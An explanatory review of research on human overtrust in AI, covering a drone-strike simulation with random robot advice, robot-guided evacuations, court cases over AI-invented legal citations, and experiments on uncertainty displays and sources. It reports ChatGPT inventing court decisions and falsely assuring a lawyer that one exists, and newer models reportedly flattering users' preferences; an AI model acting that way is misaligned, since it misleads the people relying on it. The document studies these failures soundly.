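Participants made a first judgement and rated their confidence in it. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants repeated both steps before choosing whether to fire a missile or withdraw. The robot agreed with the first judgement at half of the destinations and disagreed at the other half, regardless of who was right, so its advice was no more accurate than a coin toss. Participants never learned whether their choices had been correct.

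In its scripted introduction, the robot told participants that it could process this kind of image, that it could make mistakes, and that the final decisions were theirs. It then agreed with them in a practice round. The researchers also showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction a drone strike causes. They explained that sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect civilians by never firing.

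Experiment 1 had 135 university students. About half sat near a life-sized humanoid robot, and the rest saw the same robot projected on a screen. In Experiment 2, 423 American adults took part online, each with one of three robots: the humanoid from Experiment 1, a box-like, camera-equipped machine that spoke the same lines, or the same machine giving its opinions only as text.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
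|---|---|---|
| First judgements that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgements kept after the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Judgements reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final judgements that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Missile decisions that went against the first judgement after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference in Experiment 1. In Experiment 2, people reversed 67.9% of their judgements when the humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when the talking machine did and 65.1% when the silent, text-only machine did. The two talking robots also commented on people's choices, with lines such as "Thank you for changing your mind". This social pressure can explain only a little of the effect, since people reversed nearly as many judgements with the text-only machine.

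In both experiments, participants were less willing to change a judgement from ally to enemy than from enemy to ally. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. They suggest that people might be more resistant to bad advice to harm someone than to bad advice to hold back.

### How much damage the advice did

The fall in accuracy from 72.1% to 53.8% covers only the targets on which the robot disagreed. People almost always kept their first answer when it agreed, so their accuracy across all 12 targets must have fallen by about half as much, to roughly 63%. UC Merced's press release, *Study* (2024), leaves out this distinction and gives the accuracy of final choices as about 50%.

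There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it disagreed with a right one. If people's first judgements were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, the figures for Experiment 1 imply that when it disagreed, people gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The 53% is a measure of overreliance. The higher rate for wrong answers shows that people had some idea of when their memory had failed, which limited the harm from the robot's random advice.

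The same calculation for Experiment 2 implies that people reversed 70% of their right answers and 62% of their wrong ones, but Holbrook and colleagues report that people were less likely to reverse right answers. The published rates fit that finding only if at least 75% of first judgements were right on the targets where the robot disagreed, compared with 65% overall. That seems unlikely because the robot disagreed at random. The reversal rate in Experiment 2 is similar to the one in Experiment 1, but the size of the drop in accuracy is less certain.

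### When to switch

Following random advice looks foolish, but participants did not know that it was random. Suppose that a person is right with probability p and a robot with probability r, and that their mistakes are independent. If they disagree on a question with two answers, exactly one of them is right, and

chance that the robot is right = r(1 − p) / [r(1 − p) + p(1 − r)]

This is above 50% whenever r is greater than p, so someone who wants to be right should switch if the robot is more likely than they are to be right about that target, and keep their answer if it is less likely. For example, a person who is 55% sure and thinks the robot is right 90% of the time should conclude, after a disagreement, that the robot has an 88% chance of being right.

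Participants' average confidence in their first judgements was 55 out of 100 in Experiment 1 and 56 in Experiment 2. The scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely" confident, so these numbers are not necessarily probabilities of being right. Someone who was guessing might reasonably choose a number close to 0, even though a guess would be right half the time. If the numbers were probabilities, even a mediocre robot would have been worth following. Judging by their actual accuracy, however, the students in Experiment 1 should have switched, on average, only if the robot was right more than 72% of the time.

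Many participants probably thought the robot was better at the task than they were. In Experiment 2, they rated the robot's ability and their own from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect), giving the robot an average of 3.78 and themselves 2.85. Anyone who thought the robot was the better judge of every target should have switched whenever it disagreed with them, but participants switched about two-thirds of the time.

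Participants also chose sensibly when to switch. In Experiment 1, their initial confidence averaged 66 for the answers they kept after a disagreement and 49 for those they reversed. The figures in Experiment 2 were almost the same. Their behaviour was close to what the rule recommends for someone with their beliefs about the robot, so their mistake was mainly in those beliefs.

Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants had reason to doubt the robot, because it admitted it was fallible and then disagreed with them half the time. The admission was not very informative, since a system that is right 95% of the time is also fallible. Recording eight symbols and recalling one is also easy for a computer with a camera, so people had good reason to expect the robot to do better than they did. A warning that the robot was right about half the time would have given them a reason never to switch.

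The disagreements were also weak evidence against the robot's reliability. A person who is right 72% of the time and a robot that is right 95% of the time would disagree on about 30% of targets. Over 12 targets, they would still disagree six or more times in about 12% of cases. Someone who thought they were right only 55% of the time would expect five or six disagreements with such a robot, which is almost exactly what participants saw.

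The participants overtrusted the robot, since its advice was random and they thought it much better than a coin toss. But the experiments give little reason to think that they deferred against their better judgement, or that they would have treated a human partner differently. Neither experiment included a human adviser for comparison, or an accurate robot to test whether people would have followed good advice more than bad.

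### Perceived intelligence

After the last target, participants rated the robot's intelligence on a five-point scale, and the average was close to 4 for every version. In both experiments, people who rated the robot as more intelligent reversed more of their judgements when it disagreed and gained more confidence when it agreed. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their minds at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, not just out of politeness or obedience.

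Some of the published coefficients for this relationship are negative, which would normally mean that people who thought the robot was intelligent reversed their decisions less often. The text consistently describes the opposite, so the sign probably comes from how the researchers coded the outcome.

A bigger problem is that participants rated the robot after the task. Someone who has just let a robot decide whether to fire a missile has a motive to think it intelligent, because otherwise they may have killed civilians on bad advice. People who remembered the symbols poorly might also have switched more often and been more impressed by a robot that seemed sure of itself. The correlation is consistent with perceived intelligence causing reliance, but following the robot could equally have raised the ratings.

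The comparison between the physical and projected robots does not settle whether perceived intelligence affects how often people follow a robot's advice. Participants rated the physical robot slightly more intelligent (4.09 against 3.86) but did not follow it detectably more. A difference that small might have little effect on behaviour even if perceived intelligence matters. Researchers could get a clearer answer by collecting the ratings before the first target, or by describing the same robot to different people as more or less capable.

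People may also consider a machine competent at some kinds of judgement but not others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. Participants' explanations may be unreliable, but accepting a robot's advice about which symbol appeared in a photograph is different from accepting it about whether an attack is justified.

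In UC Merced's press release, Holbrook suggested that participants thought highly of the robots because people see AI do extraordinary things in one domain and assume that it will be just as good in another. The experiments did not test this interpretation, since the researchers did not vary what participants had seen AI do elsewhere. Participants may not have needed to generalise from other domains, because the robot had told them that it was programmed for images like these.

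To test the idea, researchers could show some participants a robot that excels at an unrelated task and others a robot that does badly at it, then compare how often each group reversed its judgements. Some carry-over between tasks is likely, as in the experiment with grammar, travel and picture questions.

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, also discuss people who assume that what works in one situation will work in another. Their experiment tested a simpler inference, that past success at a task predicts future success at the same task. They asked 110 people to imagine leaving a cat at home with a feeding robot for four weeks. Each day, participants chose between a safari, during which they could not call for help, and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat.

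The robot worked nearly all the time, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth week. As it kept succeeding, people trusted it more and checked less. Reports from other users and a demonstration of the robot's skill had little effect, or an effect that soon faded. This fits the speed-dating experiments, in which a model's record outweighed its stated accuracy. Participants in the drone task had no record to judge by, so first impressions could matter more.

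### A guide that had just lost its way

People sometimes trust a robot even after it has failed. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot lead people to a meeting room and then staged a fire. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It led some participants straight to the room, but with others it first entered the wrong room and drove round in circles.

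While participants sat reading with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. People who opened the door saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had seen it perform badly minutes earlier.

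The researchers also tried other kinds of failure. According to Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot stopped moving in front of several participants and an experimenter told them it had broken down. Robinette told R&D World that of the 42 people in all versions, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left by the marked exit. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) give a slightly different count in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon*, where 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood by it, as did all 13 who had not.

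Following the robot in the main experiment may have been reasonable, because it pointed to a real exit and smoke filled the hallway people had entered through. The experiment also had no comparison group without a robot, so nobody knows how many people would have chosen the back exit anyway. A small follow-up, in which the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, provides better evidence of overreliance. Most people still did not leave by the safe route they knew, although some may have hesitated without following the robot.

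The label on the robot's side may also have affected participants' trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers' concern that participants believed in the robot's stated purpose even after seeing it fail. A label is a kind of reputation, but every participant saw the same one, so its effect is unknown.

### Why failure mattered in a maze but not in smoke

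The result surprised the researchers because many people in their simulations had stopped using a robot after it failed. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) describes two online experiments in which people had to find their way out of two virtual mazes. Before each maze, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. In the version presented as an emergency, half of those whose robot failed in the first maze stopped using it in the second, compared with 3% of those whose robot guided them well.

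In another version, which offered a bonus for a fast exit, 70% of the people whose robot had failed used it again, although only about half still said they trusted it. Some said a poor guide was better than none, and others were curious. People can therefore rely on a robot they do not trust, even after seeing it fail.

A later simulation more closely resembled the real building. The robot took a long detour to a virtual meeting room, and an unexpected emergency followed. The robot then asked people whether they wanted it to guide them out. Wagner, Robinette and Howard report that people who had seen the detour were much less likely to accept.

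The researchers made people decide whether to use the robot in both simulated emergencies, but nobody asked them to decide in the real building. Wagner and colleagues found that most participants there had recognised the robot's earlier mistake, but that many had not noticed the exit sign and had focused almost entirely on the robot. They may never have compared routes. If so, a bad record reduces reliance mainly when something prompts people to consider an alternative. The drone task prompted them to do so at every target, so inattention cannot explain the reversals there.

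Other explanations are possible. Some participants said they smelled the smoke but did not feel in immediate danger, and some treated it as part of the experiment. Researchers at Georgia Tech suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Ullrich and colleagues propose that people in danger may welcome sharing responsibility, even with a robot.

Participants' own accounts are of limited help in choosing between these explanations. When the researchers asked whether they had trusted the robot, 81% said following it meant they had. Wagner and colleagues think these people inferred their trust from what they had just done. The participants who called the drone robots intelligent after following their advice could have reasoned the same way.

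People do not follow robots in every emergency. Nayyar and Wagner (2023), in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, note that in their earlier simulations people often followed a crowd despite the robot's directions. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people were more likely to go against the crowd when the robot explained itself. A crowd, like the question in the maze, may show people that they have another option.

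Members of both research teams have since moved the evacuation into virtual reality, where they can stage a more frightening emergency without putting anyone at risk. Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022), in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, describe versions with a fire and with a gunman. The robot makes two obvious navigation errors before the emergency starts. Participants also practise leaving a building by any exit they like, so they know they can leave without the robot.

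*Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2023) adds the comparison that the 2016 experiment lacked. When the shooting begins, the robot tells some participants that it is shutting down. It advises the rest to hide, then tries to lead them towards a distant exit near the gunman, although they have seen other people escape through closer ones. The paper reports that participants took the attack seriously and behaved much as people had in earlier studies, but does not give the number who followed the robot in each group.

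## Invented citations in court filings

A lawyer who cites a court decision that does not exist can be fined and lose clients and reputation, while people who follow a robot's bad advice in a simulation lose very little. The lawyer usually also has to explain the mistake to a judge. Unlike most experiments, court records therefore contain professionals' own accounts, often under oath, of why they relied on AI in real work.

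### Mata v. Avianca

In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case because he had missed the deadline set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, looked for earlier decisions in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. ChatGPT had invented six of the decisions he cited.

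Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes how this happened. Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases. He had never used ChatGPT before and knew of it from press reports and conversations with family. He testified that he "falsely assumed" it was "like a super search engine".

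Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT was a search engine affected how he interpreted later warnings. A search engine can return an irrelevant case, but it does not make one up. When he could not find the full text of one decision, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access. Fortune (2023) reported that he told the court he had believed ChatGPT was getting cases from a source he could not reach. He therefore took a failed search as a sign that the other databases were incomplete.

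That reasoning could survive one failed search, but not many. Suppose a lawyer sees only a 1% chance that a chatbot has invented its cases, and expects 30% of real cases to be missing from the databases. One failed search raises the 1% to about 3%. If seven searches fail, and each failure is independent of the others,

chance that the cases are invented = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.3⁷) ≈ 98%

Two weeks after Schwartz's firm filed its argument, Avianca's lawyers listed seven decisions they could not find. The firm did not withdraw the argument.

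Schwartz also said that the decisions looked authentic, with case names, judges from the right courts and detailed legal analysis. Castel called the analysis in *Varghese* "gibberish". The decision starts as a claim about one man's death and becomes another man's complaint that an airline kept him off an overbooked flight. The format was still convincing, but that is poor evidence that a case exists. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks these incidents, points out in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) that legal citations always follow the same pattern, which makes them easy for AI to imitate.

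### Asking the chatbot to check itself

Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. If a chatbot answers yes for both real and invented cases, its answer doesn't help a lawyer tell which are real.

Schwartz gave two accounts of this exchange. In his *Affidavit* (2023), sworn in May, he wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability" of its content, which suggested that he had asked before relying on the cases. In June he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already strongly suspected that *Varghese* was fake. Only the first account describes overtrust, since in the second the exchange was a test that confirmed his doubts. Castel treated the contradiction as evidence of bad faith. The exchange is therefore weak evidence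 that the chatbot's assurance persuaded Schwartz of anything.

Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, his colleague Peter LoDuca and their firm, largely for ignoring warnings and misleading the court. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision. Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

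LoDuca had signed the filing because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court. LoDuca read none of the cases and checked the text only for style, because he trusted the reputation of Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years. Schwartz had relied on a chatbot he barely knew. There is no evidence in the affidavit or the order that the speed of ChatGPT's replies influenced anyone.

### Tools sold as free of hallucinations

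A lawyer who has heard about Mata's case might switch to a product designed for legal research. The companies that sell these products have made strong claims about hallucinations, the usual term for false statements that a model presents as fact. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext wrote that its tool, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that retrieval-augmented generation reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". In this technique, the system searches a database for relevant documents, then gives them to a language model to use in its answer.

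Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three such tools in *Hallucination-Free?* and concluded that the companies had overstated their claims. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them in advance so that they could not pick the ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 concerned law that had changed or differed between courts, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put the questions to the tools between March and May 2024 and marked the answers by hand.

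The researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. An answer could count as hallucinated even if every case in it was real. In one example, they asked LexisNexis's tool about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, and it cited a real case that a different judge had decided. Answers that avoided the question or gave no sources for their main claims counted as incomplete.

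The last column of the table follows from the others. It leaves out incomplete answers and shows what share of the rest were hallucinated.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

For comparison, GPT-4 without a legal database hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three legal tools had lower rates overall. But Magesh and colleagues found that when the two Thomson Reuters tools did answer, their answers were no more trustworthy than GPT-4's, within the margin of error. Westlaw's answers were also the longest, at 350 words on average, which gave them more chances to include a mistake.

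Both companies objected. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that the first version of the study had tested only Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The company said this tool, which searches practical guides, was not meant for researching case law. The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to its main Westlaw tool. The company then gave them access, and the main tool was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

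LexisNexis said its own analysis had found a much lower rate, and that the researchers had used a broader definition of hallucination and tested an old version. It also stressed that its promise covered "linked" citations, meaning that users could open the cited source. That promise can be literally true while the answer is wrong, because a real case may not support the answer that cites it. A lawyer who took "hallucination-free" to mean "correct" would therefore overtrust the tool.

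The study measured the tools' errors but did not test whether lawyers believed the advertisements or accepted the wrong answers. In the speed-dating experiments, claims about the model's accuracy influenced people most before they saw its track record. Lawyers who never open the cited cases do not see their tool's track record.

The study tested versions that are now old. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study did not cover LexisNexis's Protégé or Westlaw's CoCounsel, both released in 2025. No similar independent test seems to have covered them since. The closest evidence concerns general-purpose models and academic references. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* summarises an analysis of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, in which the newer ones almost never cited nonexistent sources.

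If that improvement extends to law, wholly invented cases should become rarer. False quotations from real cases may be slower to disappear, and they are harder to notice because the cited case exists. In the same analysis, newer models were more likely to approve of users' preferences. That could be a problem for lawyers who ask only for cases that support their side, as Schwartz did.

### Counting the cases

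Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is the most widely cited count. It mainly lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), it contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The number of cases per quarter fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

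The fall may turn out smaller than it looks. The database held 1,455 cases on 17 May, 879 more than about six months earlier, but the quarterly figures imply only about 700 new cases in that time. Charlotin has probably been adding older decisions as he finds them. If so, the counts for recent quarters will rise too.

Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the people in the database were representing themselves. The pattern is similar in Britain, where Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally classes 64% of 100 entries as involving people without a lawyer, 18% as involving lawyers, and the rest as mixed or unclear. Lee's list includes suspected cases, and he warns that an entry does not prove anyone used AI.

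The true number of filings with invented material must be higher than these counts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many errors probably go unnoticed, that judges do not mention every error they notice, and that most American decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search.

Nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI, so a count of those with invented cases cannot give an error rate. If the number of AI-assisted filings doubled while the share with invented cases halved, the count would stay the same. AI use is growing. Hicks cites a 2026 survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The records also omit lawyers who spot an invented case and delete it, so we cannot calculate a rate of overreliance.

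### Why lawyers said they relied on it

In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeal decided in April 2026, a court-appointed lawyer named Howe admitted that his briefs contained false quotations generated by Westlaw's AI tool, CoCounsel. A staff member had uploaded documents to produce a first draft, which Howe then worked on for six hours. The cited cases were real, which may have made the errors easier to miss.

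Howe said that he was unfamiliar with the program and had not used it this way for an appeal before. He also said that he had never faced discipline in a 40-year career, according to an extract published by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In his reported explanation, he does not mention Westlaw's reputation or advertising, although this looks like a case where a trusted name could matter. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) reports that the court removed him from the appeal and denied him payment.

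A Louisiana case from May 2026 gives clearer evidence of overtrust. According to The Straits Times, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a draft that a lawyer had written with the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven more quotations that were false or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and sent him on a course. The court said he had believed the output was accurate. Participants in the algorithm-aversion studies became less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes, but this lawyer continued to rely on Claude after learning of its errors.

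Another lawyer, Tom Applewhite, gave a more specific reason for his confidence after using AI to answer a judge's questions during a hearing in Illinois. He said that his closed system drew on ten years of case records and that he had prepared it carefully. IBTimes UK's *Lawyer Used AI to Answer Nearly Every Question From a Judge* reports that the judge saw no sign of him assessing the answers and banned AI from oral argument in her courtroom. But she found no invented citations in his written filings. His case shows heavy reliance on AI, but not necessarily overreliance.

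These explanations are hard to trust fully because the lawyers gave them to judges who could punish them. In Mata's case, Judge Castel had raised the issue of sanctions himself, and the law allowed him to impose them only if the lawyers had acted in bad faith. Schwartz's statement that he had believed the cases were real was therefore a legal defence as well as a description of what he thought. Castel did not accept that Schwartz had continued to believe this until May.

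Lawyers can file invented citations out of haste or neglect, without overtrusting AI. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) describes *Mercante v. Tarzia*, decided in October 2026, in which a lawyer admitted using AI to find cases and filing them unchecked. His admission establishes overreliance but not overtrust, since he may simply not have bothered to check. According to Goble's *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name*, a Massachusetts lawyer blamed his errors partly on rushing to file before a holiday.

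Goble also describes a senior Delaware lawyer whom a judge fined $2,500 in November 2026 over a brief containing quotations invented by AI. He almost certainly knew the risk, because he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had trained more than 200 people and required an experienced lawyer to check anything AI produced, but he signed the brief without checking it.

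## Interfaces that show where an answer may be wrong

A well-known AI product can cite an invented court decision as quickly as a real one, so speed and reputation seldom help users decide which answers to check. Researchers have therefore tried adding signs to individual answers, such as coloured highlights, expressions of doubt and links to sources. These signs may help users tell right answers from wrong ones, or they may only make users more cautious about every answer, so that they reject some right ones.

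### Choosing a car with AI search

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) first measured what happens when the interface doesn't show where an answer may be wrong. They asked 90 people from Mechanical Turk to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between two vehicles in each of five rounds. The better vehicle was the one with more cargo space for its length. Fifty-one participants used an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5, and the other 39 used an ordinary search engine built on Bing.

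| | Ordinary search | AI search |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Average queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the first four choices | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the fifth choice | 93% | 47% |

The fifth choice included a Toyota 4Runner, for which the AI often gave the cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. AI search halved the time people needed and did not reduce their accuracy until the AI made a mistake.

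The 47% accuracy rate understates the overreliance, because some participants worded their queries in ways that got a correct answer from the AI even on the fifth choice. All 27 who got a wrong answer chose the wrong vehicle, and none went back to check the answer. The 24 who chose correctly had all received accurate information, including the 11 who had submitted four or more queries. Participants rated the AI's results as just as reliable as the ordinary search engine's, so they were probably unaware of the mistake.

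### Red and green numbers

In a second experiment, all 120 participants used AI search. A language model assigns a probability to each token it generates, and Spatharioti and colleagues coloured a measurement red if its probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. One group saw both colours, another saw only red and a third saw plain text.

The AI was reliable on the first two choices and prone to error on the third. On the third, 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. Accuracy on the first two choices was similarly high in all three groups.

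The coloured highlighting worked mainly by prompting people to check. Among those who saw it and began by asking the AI to compare the two vehicles directly, 5 of 24 asked a useful follow-up question on the second choice and 15 of 31 did so on the third. This suggests that highlighting helped people tell doubtful answers from reliable ones, because they checked more when the answer was doubtful. They took longer, but there was no sign that they rejected more right answers.

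However, the experiment tested the highlighting under favourable conditions. The researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the third choice. Red therefore appeared mostly on numbers that were likely to be wrong, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right ones. In ordinary use, a second query may repeat the mistake. The experiment also did little to test how people react when a correct number appears in red.

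Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested uncertainty displays under less favourable conditions. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each reasoning step, and others saw the less probable words shaded red.

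| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 83% | 52% |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% |
| A score for each step | 82% | 52% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% |

Shading words made people agree with the AI more often, by a statistically significant amount. But acceptance of right and wrong answers rose by about the same amount, so people got no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. None of the displays detectably improved accuracy. People who saw a score for each step also clicked fewer links and made fewer web searches. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that this display let people judge reliability without outside help, but their judgements were no more accurate than anyone else's.

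*PaperTrail* (2026) summarises research in which highlighting uncertain words reduced overreliance but often slowed people down and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites a study, possibly the same one, in which highlighting also led people to reject more right answers.

### Why the displayed confidence has to be accurate

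These conflicting results are less surprising given that the colours show the probability of each word, not the probability that a statement is true. A model might assign a low probability to a word because several synonyms would fit equally well, and a high probability to a common misconception. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept displays that showed too much confidence in wrong answers, because current methods often produce such displays.

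Suppose an AI gives 100 answers and 80 are right. A user accepts any answer shown with at least 90% confidence and looks up the rest, always finding the correct answer. The table compares three displays.

| Display | Answers looked up | Mistakes caught | Mistakes accepted | Mistakes the user expects to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% on 50 answers and 64% on 50, both accurate | 50 | 18 | 2 | 2 |
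| The same figures assigned at random | 50 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| 96% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 20 | 4 |

The user follows the same sensible rule each time. With the random figures, the user checks as much as with the accurate ones but accepts five times as many mistakes. With the overconfident figures, the user checks nothing and accepts all 20 mistakes.

Confidence figures are calibrated if they match the success rate, so that 80% of the answers marked "80%" are right. To show users which answers to check, the figures must also be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. If a system is right 80% of the time, marking every answer "80%" would be perfectly calibrated but would give users no way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

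Even accurate confidence figures can mislead people who misunderstand them. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users, some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so the user didn't need to.

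The same researchers then showed 5,151 people a single exchange with a chatbot. Signs of high or low confidence slightly affected people's opinions of the chatbot, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured ratings, not reliance.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions, and everyone could search the internet. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with an expression of doubt, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but...").

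| Group | Agreement with the AI | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

On both measures, only the version with first-person doubt differed significantly from the version without doubt. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system in future, although they rated its trustworthiness about the same. The comparison between "Morgan" and the black box suggested that human-like presentation can encourage people to use an AI for everything, but first-person doubt did not make this system seem any more human.

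The researchers randomly chose which answers would express doubt, so the wording gave no information about accuracy. It could improve people's decisions only by changing how they treated the answers. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of the others, and a search can reveal which answers are wrong.

Kim, Liao and colleagues also ran an unplanned analysis that separated the questions the AI had answered correctly from those it had answered incorrectly. The figures below cover the two groups that saw some doubtful answers.

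| Wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no doubt expressed | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, doubt expressed | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, no doubt expressed | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, doubt expressed | 83.1% | 52.0% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people rejected 3 more right answers in 100 and about 8 more wrong ones. When it expressed doubt impersonally, they rejected about 12 more right answers and 15 more wrong ones. In the first-person group, the ratio of accepted to rejected answers fell by about 30% whether the answers were right or wrong, which looks more like general caution than a better ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

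The comparison between groups is more favourable. People who never saw doubt accepted 67% of wrong answers, while the first-person group accepted about 52% and accepted right answers at least as often as people who never saw doubt. Occasional doubt may have made people more careful with every answer, including those shown without doubt.

General caution helped in this experiment because the AI was wrong half the time. But if first-person doubt appeared at random and always had the effects in the table, it would lower users' accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal doubt, the threshold would be about 57%. Doubt that appeared mainly on wrong answers would be much more useful, but the experiment did not test that.

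People still relied too much on the AI when it expressed doubt in the first person, accepting almost half of its wrong answers. Some would have made those mistakes anyway, since people without the AI got the same questions wrong 35% of the time.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers, and many now add links. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither, and asked participants not to search elsewhere.

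| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers were shown with nothing added, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of pilot participants could answer, so Theta's mistakes often matched what people already believed.

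Explanations made users more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, so they clearly helped users tell the two apart.

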